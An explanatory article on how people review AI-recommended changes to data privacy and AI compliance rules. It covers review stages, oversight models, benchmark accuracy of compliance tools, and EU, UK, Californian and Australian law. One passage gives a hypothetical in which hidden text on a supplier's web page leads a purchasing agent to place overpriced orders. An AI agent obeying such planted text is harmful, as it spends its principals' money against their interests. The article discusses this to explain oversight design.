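# Human review of AI-recommended changes to data privacy and AI compliance policies

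## What is an AI-driven policy change, and who can review it?

Human review of AI-recommended policy changes means that a person examines a new or altered rule that an AI system has proposed, then accepts, changes or rejects it before the organisation applies it. The rules concern personal data (how long a company keeps it, who may open it) or AI systems themselves (which uses count as high-risk, what score triggers an action). Companies already buy software that does part of this work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) describes DataGrail, a privacy-management vendor whose product ranks a client's data risks and drafts a privacy impact assessment for a person to approve.

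A *policy change* is any change to a rule that an organisation applies to data or AI systems, whether the rule is text for people or a setting in software. An *AI-recommended change* is a policy change that an AI system proposes or drafts and that takes effect only after someone approves it. The broader term *AI-driven* also covers changes that AI systems make to settings without approval. *Advance review* means that a person examines a change before it takes effect.

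Take an online retailer whose AI system proposes three changes:

- (a) correct an address in the privacy notice;
- (b) keep customer support chats for two years instead of 90 days, in order to train a model;
- (c) suspend customer accounts at a fraud score of 0.80 instead of 0.90.

The retailer is imaginary, but proposals like these are routine.

### Text, code and numbers

Change (a) alters text that people read. Change (b) also starts as text, a line in the retailer's retention schedule, but it has no effect until an engineer changes the job that deletes old chats from the database. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates these two layers. A "natural language policy" tells people who may use what, and a "digital policy" is the version that compiles into something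 a machine can execute. In the guide's hospital example, the written rule lets only authorised medical personnel open a patient's record, and the digital rule compares a "personnel type" label on the user with a "record type" label on the document.

Errors can enter between the layers because written rules may be ambiguous and hard to encode. For example, someone has to decide whether a student nurse counts as medical personnel, and that decision may appear only in the code. So a manager who approves the sentence "keep support chats for two years" has not approved the deletion job, which might also cover passport photos that customers attached.

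Change (c) is a number, which can matter more than a page of text even though it looks like a technical adjustment. British police forces search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system returned more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The system's confidence threshold determined both how useful it was to detectives and how often it pointed them at the wrong people. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order lasted only until the following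 month.

### The life of a change

A policy change passes through seven steps, and a person can stand at any of them.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new law, an incident or drift in the data (a gradual shift that leaves an old setting out of date) gives a reason to act | Decide whether the rule needs to change at all |
| Draft | The AI system writes new text, code or a new number | Set the goal and limits beforehand; edit the draft |
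| Impact assessment | The organisation estimates whom the change affects, and how | Write or check the estimate; demand a test on past data |
| Approval | The change gains or fails to gain permission | Accept, alter or reject it |
| Release | The change takes effect, at once or in stages | Permit each stage, or watch and halt |
| Monitoring | Software or staff compare the effects with the estimate | Investigate and step in |
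| Reversal | The organisation restores the old rule | Order the reversal; repair the harm already done |

For high-risk uses of personal data, EU and UK law require the third step to take the form of a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), a written risk assessment completed before the processing starts.

Microsoft sells a product that follows nearly the whole sequence. Its Conditional Access agent suggests changes to the rules on who may sign in to a company's systems and under what conditions, such as a second proof of identity. Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent* describes the early steps. The agent looks for users and applications that existing rules don't cover and drafts a new rule in "report-only" mode, which records what the rule would have done without enforcing it. An administrator can read the agent's reasoning,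 see a graph of the likely impact and, if the agent proposes amending an existing rule, compare the changed lines. The administrator then applies the suggestion, marks it as reviewed without applying it, or hides it for 14 days.

The next step is release, which has five phases, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*. The agent sorts the workforce into these phases, from small groups where it expects little disruption to larger ones where it expects more. The administrator can edit the groups and moves the rollout from one phase to the next. If the new rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase, the rollout pauses automatically and the administrator receives a report on the failures.

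This is a careful design, but the 10% limit detects only rules that are too strict. A rule that admitted people it should keep out would block hardly anyone, so it would never reach the limit. Likewise, the retailer's change (b) wouldn't affect any figure on a dashboard, because keeping chats longer locks no customer out. Change (b) can also be harder to reverse. Restoring an old sign-in rule restores access within minutes, but if the retailer has already trained a model on two years of chats, going back to 90 days deletes the older chats without removing what the model learned from them.

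People can have two powers across these steps. An *override* is a person's decision to reject, alter or reverse what the AI recommended or did. *Stop authority* is the power to halt a whole system or rollout. A person may hold one without the other. Microsoft's administrator, for example, can decline any suggestion and pause any rollout but cannot stop the agent during a run, which may take only a few minutes.

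### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each change or decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, describes the first as oversight before the system acts and the second as oversight afterward, with a way to undo the action. Its non-binding guide usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse.

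People can also oversee AI less directly, by setting the objectives and reviewing results in aggregate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls this "over the loop".

Commercial fraud control, which is similar to the retailer's change (c), uses all three arrangements. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes how a merchant can set a blocking threshold by hand after testing it on past payments, which puts a person in the loop. The merchant can instead choose a goal, such as "maximize revenue", and leave the thresholds to Stripe's models. Another control automatically tightens the threshold when the software detects a fraud attack and relaxes it afterwards, while the merchant watches the analytics.

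Approval in the loop can catch an error before it hurts anyone, but it takes time and attention, and attention runs out first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a loan company where one person reviews about 300 AI proposals in a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each over eight hours. Such haste allows *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Some organisations will want to measure the problem with a *seeded error*, a deliberately flawed recommendation placed among real ones to see whether reviewers notice it.

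Monitoring on the loop keeps the system fast and catches failures that show up as a visible anomaly, but harm builds up before anyone reacts, and people become less vigilant when little goes wrong. Supervision from over the loop needs the fewest people and is best for spotting slow trends, but it detects harm to individuals late. In another hypothetical case from Darapaneni and colleagues, hidden text on a supplier's web page misleads a purchasing agent, which places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

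The same book turns the choice into a formula. Let *a* be the share of actions that go ahead without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* the rate at which errors spread through further unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa).

If harm exceeds the cost of review (*h* > *c*), the lowest-cost policy is to review everything. If harm is below that cost and errors spread, the best unreviewed share is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), as long as this is between 0 and 1. With *β* at 1.5 and harm at 80% of the review cost, about 8% of actions should go unreviewed.

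The paper presents this as a conceptual model and acknowledges that nobody has estimated its parameters. The equation also assumes perfect reviewers, since it counts no harm from a reviewed action. In practice, a reviewer who approves by reflex adds the cost of review without reducing the harm. Still, the model favours advance review far more often for rules than for single actions, because the organisation bears the cost of reviewing a rule once, while *h* has to include the harm from every decision the rule will produce.

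### What each reviewer knows

Even a review at the right step achieves little if the wrong person does it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs a technical means to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. A similar concept, *meaningful human involvement*, is review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

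No single employee is likely to have all the information needed for a policy change, so AESIA wants business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors in the governance structure. IAPP, the international association of privacy professionals, says an organisation has to know why it wants a human in the loop before it can choose the right person.

At the retailer, the compliance officer knows which obligations apply and what the company has already promised. That officer would recall that the company told customers in its privacy notice that their chats are deleted after 90 days, so change (b) would make the notice false. The *data protection officer* (DPO) is the independent adviser on data protection whom EU and UK law require some organisations to appoint. A DPO considers the same change from the customers' side, since someone who wrote in about a late parcel may not expect the message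 to be used to train a model.

Risk managers know how much loss the company has agreed to bear, and they can compare one risk with another. At a steady volume, two years of chats is about eight times as much data as 90 days of chats, and a breach would expose all of it. For change (c), they would weigh fraud losses against the sales and goodwill lost by wrongly suspending customers.

Other knowledge comes only from daily work with the cases or the systems. A fraud analyst, the domain expert for change (c), knows that a burst of orders to new addresses in December is usually someone sending presents. A support manager knows that customers type card numbers and medical details into the chat window. The system owner, who is responsible for running a particular system, knows where the backups are stored, which other programs use the fraud score, and how long it would take to reverse a change.

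Because of these gaps, reviewers can be right about the parts they checked and still approve a bad change. The DPO might accept the purpose of change (b) without knowing about the backups, while the system owner confirms that the new deletion job works without knowing what the notice promises. Approving a change also does not transfer responsibility to the reviewer. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that oversight is a control the organisation operates, and that accountability under data protection law stays with the organisation. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that delegates work to an AI agent and the employee who reviews that agent's proposals.

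### Reviewing a rule and reviewing a case

A fraud analyst reviewing one suspended account can use the customer's purchase history, and perhaps their explanation, to judge whether that person committed fraud. The reviewer of change (c) must judge its effect on many accounts at once, without an individual customer to examine. Suppose 5,000 accounts score between 0.80 and 0.90, and the new threshold would suspend them all. The reviewer needs to know how many belong to honest customers, which groups those customers come from, and how much fraud the suspensions would prevent. If 30% belong to honest customers, approving the change would shut out 1,500 people.

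Every threshold involves a trade-off. Stripe tells its clients that blocking more transactions stops more fraud but also catches more legitimate customers, and its guidance on testing rules warns that a perfect rule is uncommon. Essex Police (2026), writing about live facial recognition, note that moving the threshold can also change the disparity between people of different ethnicity, age or gender. They say that a lower setting may reduce bias in correct identifications, whereas a higher setting reduced bias in wrong ones in the national custody database. A reviewer can't see these effects in a single file, and has to say which error matters before asking whether a new threshold is fairer.

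The main tool for judging a rule is a backtest, which applies the proposed rule to past data. It suits change (c) well because accounts scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 stayed open under the old threshold, so the retailer can see which of them turned out to be fraudulent. Raising the threshold would be harder to test, since there is no record of what the owners of suspended accounts would have done. A backtest is almost useless for change (b) because past data cannot show how customers will react to the new use of their chats or whether a breach will occur.

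Reviewing the rule and reviewing individual cases are separate safeguards, and neither replaces the other. The Home Office defended the police face searches by saying that trained officers carefully review the results before anyone takes further action. Those officers could reject a wrong match, but the threshold had already determined which faces reached them and how many of those were wrong. Conversely, a manager who approves the 0.80 threshold has not considered any individual customer. If the software then suspends accounts and nobody with real power to change the result looks at them, each suspension is still a *solely automated decision*, the term in data protection law for a decision made without meaningful human involvement.

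## How accurate are AI recommendations on privacy and compliance?

The value a review can add depends on how often the AI's recommendation is wrong, which varies greatly with the task. In tests published in the second half of 2026, a strong general-purpose model gave complete answers to almost nine in ten questions about the EU AI Act. When smaller models listed the privacy risks of real government systems, the best one found only 42% of the risks the agencies had recorded. Drafting a policy change is more like listing risks than answering a set question, because nobody tells the model what to look for.

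### Three systems and their results

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that turns a company's design documents into rules for its AI applications. A language model reads the product requirements, technical designs and code, picks out the sentences that set limits, and sorts them by whether they apply to the application's inputs or outputs. A second model checks each rule, and the system attaches examples from the documents. The result is a plain-text prompt for another language model, which allows, blocks or reports each message to or from the application. Before the prompt goes live, a security engineer approves it, asks for changes to the text, or rejects it. After a rejection, someone has to correct the source material and run the process again.

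Kholkar and Ahuja tried this on two applications already in use at a company, one in human resources (HR) and one in a security operations centre, and compared the extracted rules with a list written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the HR rules and 19% of the security rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found under 3% of the security rules, but every rule it extracted was genuine, so an engineer who read its draft without the full list would have found nothing wrong. When GPT-4o then applied the finished prompts to 100 test inputs and 100 outputs per application, it classified 68% to 73% correctly.

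These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the engineers asked for changes to both sets of rules and deployed the drafts after minimal edits. If the drafts had gaps like the ones in the test, those edits would not have filled them.

*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, whose Governance AI checks requests for data against existing rules. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.) When an employee asks a question in a chat window, an AI agent finds a dataset that could answer it and files an access request, with a purpose that it infers from the question. Governance AI compares this purpose with the company's policies and with the dataset's contract, which sets out the terms of use, and lists possible violations. The dataset's owner then approves or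 refuses the request, unless the owner has chosen automatic approval for data of that kind. The system checks again before it runs a query. In a demonstration, it refused to export a list of top customers for a luxury email campaign because the contract did not permit that purpose, even though the employee already had access to the data.

Dietz, Wider and Harrer (2025), in *Automating Data Governance with Generative AI*, tested an AI checker on 110 artificial access requests from e-commerce and life insurance. It flagged every critical case in which human experts had raised a concern. It also issued 3.6 times as many warnings as the experts, and 80% of its warnings held up on further review. For every 100 warnings from the experts, the dataset's owner would therefore have to read 360 from the checker, of which about 288 would be sound and 72 false. The experts had evidently missed many valid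 concerns or thought them not worth mentioning, so their warnings are an imperfect standard for judging the checker.

Tonnarelli and colleagues did not measure an error rate for the whole system, but they asked 16 practitioners how reliable it would have to be for them to use it in production. Ten would accept only small, rare errors, and three would accept none. One false warning in five would not meet either standard, though a false warning usually does less harm than a wrong approval.

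PASTA checks one AI system against several laws at once. The developer fills in a form with 23 sections on the system's purpose, data, testing and oversight. The software splits each law into articles, pairs them with the form's sections, and drops unrelated pairs, such as the developer's contact details and an article on risk assessment. Claude Sonnet 4 then scores each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation). A run against five laws takes under two minutes and costs about $3. The five include the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

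*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares its tool's violation scores with those of three lawyers on 324 pairs from the AI Act and California's Consumer Privacy Act. The tool came within one point of the lawyers' median score in 94% of cases, but the rank correlation was only 0.63, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. The 94% probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because most pairs involved little or no violation and were easy to score closely. The tool tended to score serious violations too low. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but a compliance officer would want the tool to err towards scoring too high.

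In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), three legal experts rated how well each of 120 excerpts from fictional technical documents complied with the AI Act, using a five-point scale. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, and one excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. The smaller o3-mini was more lenient than the experts on 54% of excerpts and stricter on under 2%. Its errors are worse than random errors of the same size because nearly all of them favour approval.

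### Newer models and newer tests

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. An answer was fully correct only if it met every item on an expert's checklist for that question. GPT-5.5, with web search or a tool for retrieving excerpts, answered 85% to 89% of questions fully correctly. Five specialist compliance assistants ranged from 62% to 90%, and only two of them beat all the off-the-shelf systems on an overall score that also covered citations, length and speed. Across all eight systems, 31% of answers to hard questions had at least one fault, compared with 17% of answers to easy ones.

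In half of the runs, the user asked the question after a longer conversation, then warned that the answer might contain errors and asked the system to think again. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89% to 85%, while a weaker system rose from 71% to 77%. Asking an AI system to check its own work is therefore a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

Impact assessments are harder for AI models. For *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) removed the privacy analysis from 73 US federal agency privacy impact assessments (the US counterpart of the DPIA) and asked five models to write a new one from the description of the system. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, found 42% of the risks the agencies had listed, and 44% of the risks it listed matched one of theirs. By comparison, the analysis of a different system, chosen at random, would have covered 19% of the agencies'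 risks. Some of the gap between the model and the agencies may come from the agencies, since a real risk that an agency overlooked counts against the model. All five models were small, so the largest current ones may do considerably better.

Organisations that want to keep personal data on their own machines often prefer open models, but these may be less accurate. *EADC* (2026), which tested 24 models on hard-to-spot compliance risks, found that no open-source model outperformed human legal experts.

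### What a reviewer can see on the page

A reviewer can't tell from an overall error rate where to look for mistakes. Suppose an AI system writes the DPIA for the retailer's change (b), which would keep customer support chats for two years to train a model. The draft could go wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind of error | Example in the draft | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed obligation | It omits how customers can have their chats deleted | A list of what the document must contain |
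| Invented source | It cites guidance that no regulator ever issued | A search for the source |
| Wrong or outdated law | It relies on the GDPR for a duty that Saudi law sets differently | Knowing where the customers live and which law is in force |
| Misapplied rule | It relies on an exception whose conditions, by its own account, the retailer does not meet | Reading the rule beside the draft |
| Right law, wrong facts | It assumes that the chats contain no card numbers | Asking someone who works with the chats |

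A misapplied rule is the only error a reviewer can detect from the draft alone, and only if the draft quotes the rule and states the facts. A false citation looks like a true one until someone opens the source.

Nothing in a model's output shows which obligations it missed, but the omissions follow a pattern. The models in Zheng and colleagues' test missed 31% of risks about security and unauthorised access but 91% of risks about people's ability to see, correct or challenge what an agency holds on them. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models draft the same DPIA 20 times under each of four prompts. The drafts always covered the categories of data and the technical safeguards. On average, they included the section on compliance mechanisms less than half the time, and some models omitted storage limits.

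The gaps also varied from draft to draft. When the prompt quoted only the GDPR's brief requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 for consistency, on a scale where 1 means every field appears in every draft. A prompt listing 21 required items raised the score to 0.77. The same list would help the reviewer, but Bücheler and colleagues checked only whether each item was present, not whether it was correct.

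Specialist knowledge matters most when a question involves two laws. Virgolin and colleagues asked when the developer of a high-risk system may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias. In 36 of 48 gradings, the answer failed to mention compliance with data protection law. A privacy lawyer would probably notice the omission, but an engineer who knew only the AI Act might not.

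### False sources and the wrong law

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models which article of a law governs a given matter, without letting them look it up. On the GDPR, they were right 94% to 100% of the time. On Saudi Arabia's data protection law, they gave a false citation 60% to 77% of the time, and asking in Arabic made no clear difference. Most of these citations named a real article on another subject, often one close to the correct article. The models also reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of their false citations. A plausible article number and a confident tone make automation bias more likely, but software that looks up every cited article in the official text would catch most such errors with little effort.

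A lookup works only if it uses the right text. In Alrajeh's test, the models attributed deadlines from Saudi Arabia's implementing regulations to the law itself in six of nine responses, and they described the contents of a repealed article in two of four responses. Virgolin and colleagues wrote their questions for the EU AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, but an amending law introduced new deadlines and prohibitions in July, so an answer that earned full marks in their test could have been out of date by August.

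Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI in 2024 to draft a policy on mobile phones in schools. The resulting document cited academic studies that do not exist and did not disclose the use of AI, according to the Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024). Stremple's *State Ed Official's Use of AI Raises Questions* (2024) reports that at least some of the false material reached members of the state Board of Education. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 915* records that errors remained in the final resolution despite reported corrections.

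A search for each title would have exposed the fake studies. Deleting them leaves the claims they supported in the text, so a reviewer who finds an invented source also needs to check whether any real evidence supports the rule.

Berlin's data protection commissioner received nearly 50% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 and named AI as the main reason, the law firm Ropes & Gray reports. The commissioner found that the legal assessments behind AI-written claims were often incomplete or wrong.

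### The right law and the wrong answer

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested AI on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", a structure that privacy laws also use. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 7 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran each of those seven cases ten more times and got no correct answers, so repeating the question would not have revealed the error. By April most of the failures had disappeared, without notice or a change in the model's name, so an organisation can't rely for long on an error rate it measured once. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival product, but they have published their test cases.

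A reviewer of policy changes should also ask whether the model responds to the change. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had five open models judge whether cases complied with a rule. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field, or turned each "must" into "must not". The verdict changed in only about 7% of cases. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time when given the rule, and almost as often without it.

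Sadhu and colleagues attribute this mostly to easy cases, which a model can settle from the facts alone, and they tested older models. Even so, the same problem could make a backtest misleading. If the retailer asked such a model to apply a new access rule to last year's requests, the model might repeat the verdicts that suited the old rule, and the change would appear to have no effect. Running the same cases with the old rule, the new rule and no rule would show whether the rule's text affects the model's verdicts.

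Errors caused by wrong facts are the hardest to measure, because these tests treated the descriptions they gave the models as true. Their error rates leave out every case in which the description was false, so the rates in daily use may well be higher. PASTA relies only on what the developer wrote on the form. Governance AI checks a purpose that another AI system inferred from a question, and the employee may intend a different use. *ContextLens* (2026) tests a method for handling missing context. The method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on AI Act cases from 71% to 88% but brought no consistent gain on GDPR cases.

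A lawyer who read the DPIA for change (b) could not tell that it described the chats wrongly, so the support manager should read it too.

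## When does the law require human review?

No general law in the EU, the UK, California or Australia requires a compliance officer to approve a policy change just because an AI system recommended it. The retailer would be wise to show the support manager its DPIA for change (b), but data protection law does not require it to. A regulator's order, a contract or industry-specific rules may require a named approver, and many companies require one in their procedures.

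General law requires that when an automated decision about an individual affects them significantly enough, a person takes part in it or is available to reconsider it. It also requires an organisation to assess a risky use of personal data before that use starts, and to revisit the assessment when the risk changes. A policy change can trigger both duties, and an organisation that meets one may still breach the other.

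### Decisions about individuals in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

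Unless an exception applies, a person must be involved before the decision takes effect. An organisation that relies on contract or consent can let software decide alone, and human review can wait until the customer objects. It must still let the customer ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU narrowed companies' common defence that their software only advises. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, and it gave only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that the lenders took the decisions, but the court disagreed. According to a summary in a letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), a score is itself an automated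 decision if the outcome of the application mainly depends on it, even when a human takes the final decision.

The judgment matters for policy changes because a new rule about how analysts use a score can change the score's legal status. Suppose the retailer's analysts treat the fraud score as one clue among several. Then an AI-recommended change requires them to suspend every account above 0.80 unless they can document an exception. The model is the same and an analyst still suspends each account, but the outcome now depends mainly on the score. If suspension affects the customer seriously enough, Article 22 probably applies to the score once the change takes effect.

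In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the individual right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, the new text would state that a company may decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision. This was still a proposal in August 2026, and in mid-October Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) still treated the existing article as the rule in force. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July.

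### Assessing a change to processing

Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing. The organisation must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its plans for reducing them. A DPIA is always required for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

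Most policy changes alter processing that is already running, so the most relevant provision for them is Article 35(11). It requires the organisation to check, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, that the processing still matches the DPIA. This applies regardless of the edit's length or whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Lowering a fraud threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 changes one digit but may well require a review, while rewriting the entire privacy notice in plainer language may not.

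The GDPR does not require a person to write the data protection impact assessment, so an AI draft is lawful, although the organisation remains responsible for its contents. An organisation that has a data protection officer must seek the officer's advice on the assessment, but management makes the final decision, even if the officer objects.

Article 36 also requires the organisation to consult the regulator before processing begins if the DPIA shows that the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can prohibit the processing. But the regulator hears about the plan only if the organisation's own assessment finds a high remaining risk, so an AI tool that scores serious problems too low, as PASTA tended to in Yang and colleagues' test, could keep a case from both management and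 the regulator.

For the retailer, the two duties work out as follows under the GDPR.

| Proposed change | Before it takes effect | Once it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct an address in the privacy notice | No assessment | No decisions about individuals to review |
| (b) Keep support chats for two years to train a model | Probably a DPIA; a legal basis for the new purpose; notice to customers | Nothing to review under Article 22, unless the model later helps to decide about people |
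| (c) Suspend accounts at a fraud score of 0.80 | A check of the existing DPIA, or a new one if none exists | Human involvement in each suspension that seriously affects the customer, unless an exception applies |

The two duties also overlap in the DPIA. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised the Dutch government that an assessment should cover compliance with Article 22. It added that organisations which use algorithms to select people for checks must examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. A retailer that followed this advice would test how change (c) affects different groups of customers and specify in the DPIA who reviews each suspension and when.

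### The AI Act's postponed rules

The AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, grade exams or assess creditworthiness. An AI system that drafts retention schedules is not on the high-risk list, and the entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. So the oversight rules will seldom apply to the AI system that recommends a policy change. They are more likely to apply to the system that the change affects, for example when someone lowers the pass mark in a hiring tool.

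Article 14 is mostly addressed to the company that builds the system. The company must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to override the system by disregarding or reversing its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

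Some users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies and lenders that score credit applicants, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. They must complete this assessment before first using the system and update it when circumstances change, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. This makes it the AI Act's nearest equivalent to a DPIA.

None of these three articles applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until 2 December 2027, the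 GDPR remains the main source of any duty to involve a person in an automated decision about a job or a loan.

### The UK, California and Australia

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a change from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. A British company may now let software make significant decisions alone if it tells people about them and lets people respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

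UK law still restricts solely automated decisions in two ways. A decision based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authorisation. A company also cannot justify any solely automated decision by relying on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance. Otherwise, the law usually requires human review only after the decision, and only if someone asks for it.

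The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO has scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in advertising, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft therefore represents the regulator's current view, which may change.

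One part of the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), is directly relevant to policy changes. Under the draft, a system that only applies a rule set by a human does not make a decision of its own. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, a person made that decision. But a lettings platform does make a decision when it evaluates a tenant's history and behaviour, then allows or refuses the lease.

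By this test, deleting chats after 90 days applies a human rule. Suspending accounts at a score of 0.80 is different because the score evaluates the customer, even though a person chose the number. The draft doesn't discuss a simple rule that an AI system wrote and a manager approved without reading. The payment card example assumes that a human made a real decision. If nobody did, the company would have trouble arguing that a person made the decision. That is a good reason to keep a record of who considered the rule and why they accepted it.

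The ICO's work on AI agents comes closer to addressing AI-recommended changes. In October 2026 it asked for evidence on how organisations manage agents and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent could do with personal data. An agent that can rewrite access rules would presumably need approval even for minor changes. But these are expectations in a consultation, and the ICO does not say which employee should approve the changes.

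California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business must notify people before using it, explain it on request and generally let them opt out. The business often does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. The rules would not normally cover a shop's decision to suspend a customer's account.

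California also requires a risk assessment before certain kinds of processing begin, and it comes closest to requiring a named approver. Someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment, and the business must record that person's name and position. However, the approver can be a product director, and they approve the assessment of the processing, not each change to a rule. The business has up to 45 days after a material change in the processing to update the assessment, so a changed rule could be in use for weeks before anyone reassessed it.

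From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, but it will not require human review. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision significantly affects someone's rights or interests. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that a program can meet this test when it is a key factor in a human's decision. Adding a reviewer therefore does not remove the duty to disclose, whereas in the EU and the UK a meaningful review takes the decision outside the special rules. If the retailer sold to Australians, change (c) might require it to update its privacy policy but not to appoint a reviewer.

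### What regulators accept as meaningful

Article 22 may not apply to a decision that a person has meaningfully reviewed, so companies have an incentive to add a reviewer who has no real influence on the decision. European regulators' joint guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement".

The ICO's draft gives the most complete short test of human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and needs the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also take the relevant data into account and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. This applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens before anyone knows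 whom it will affect.

By the same reasoning, approving the 0.80 threshold does not count as involvement in the suspensions that follow from it. In an ICO example of involvement that does count, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late several times, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

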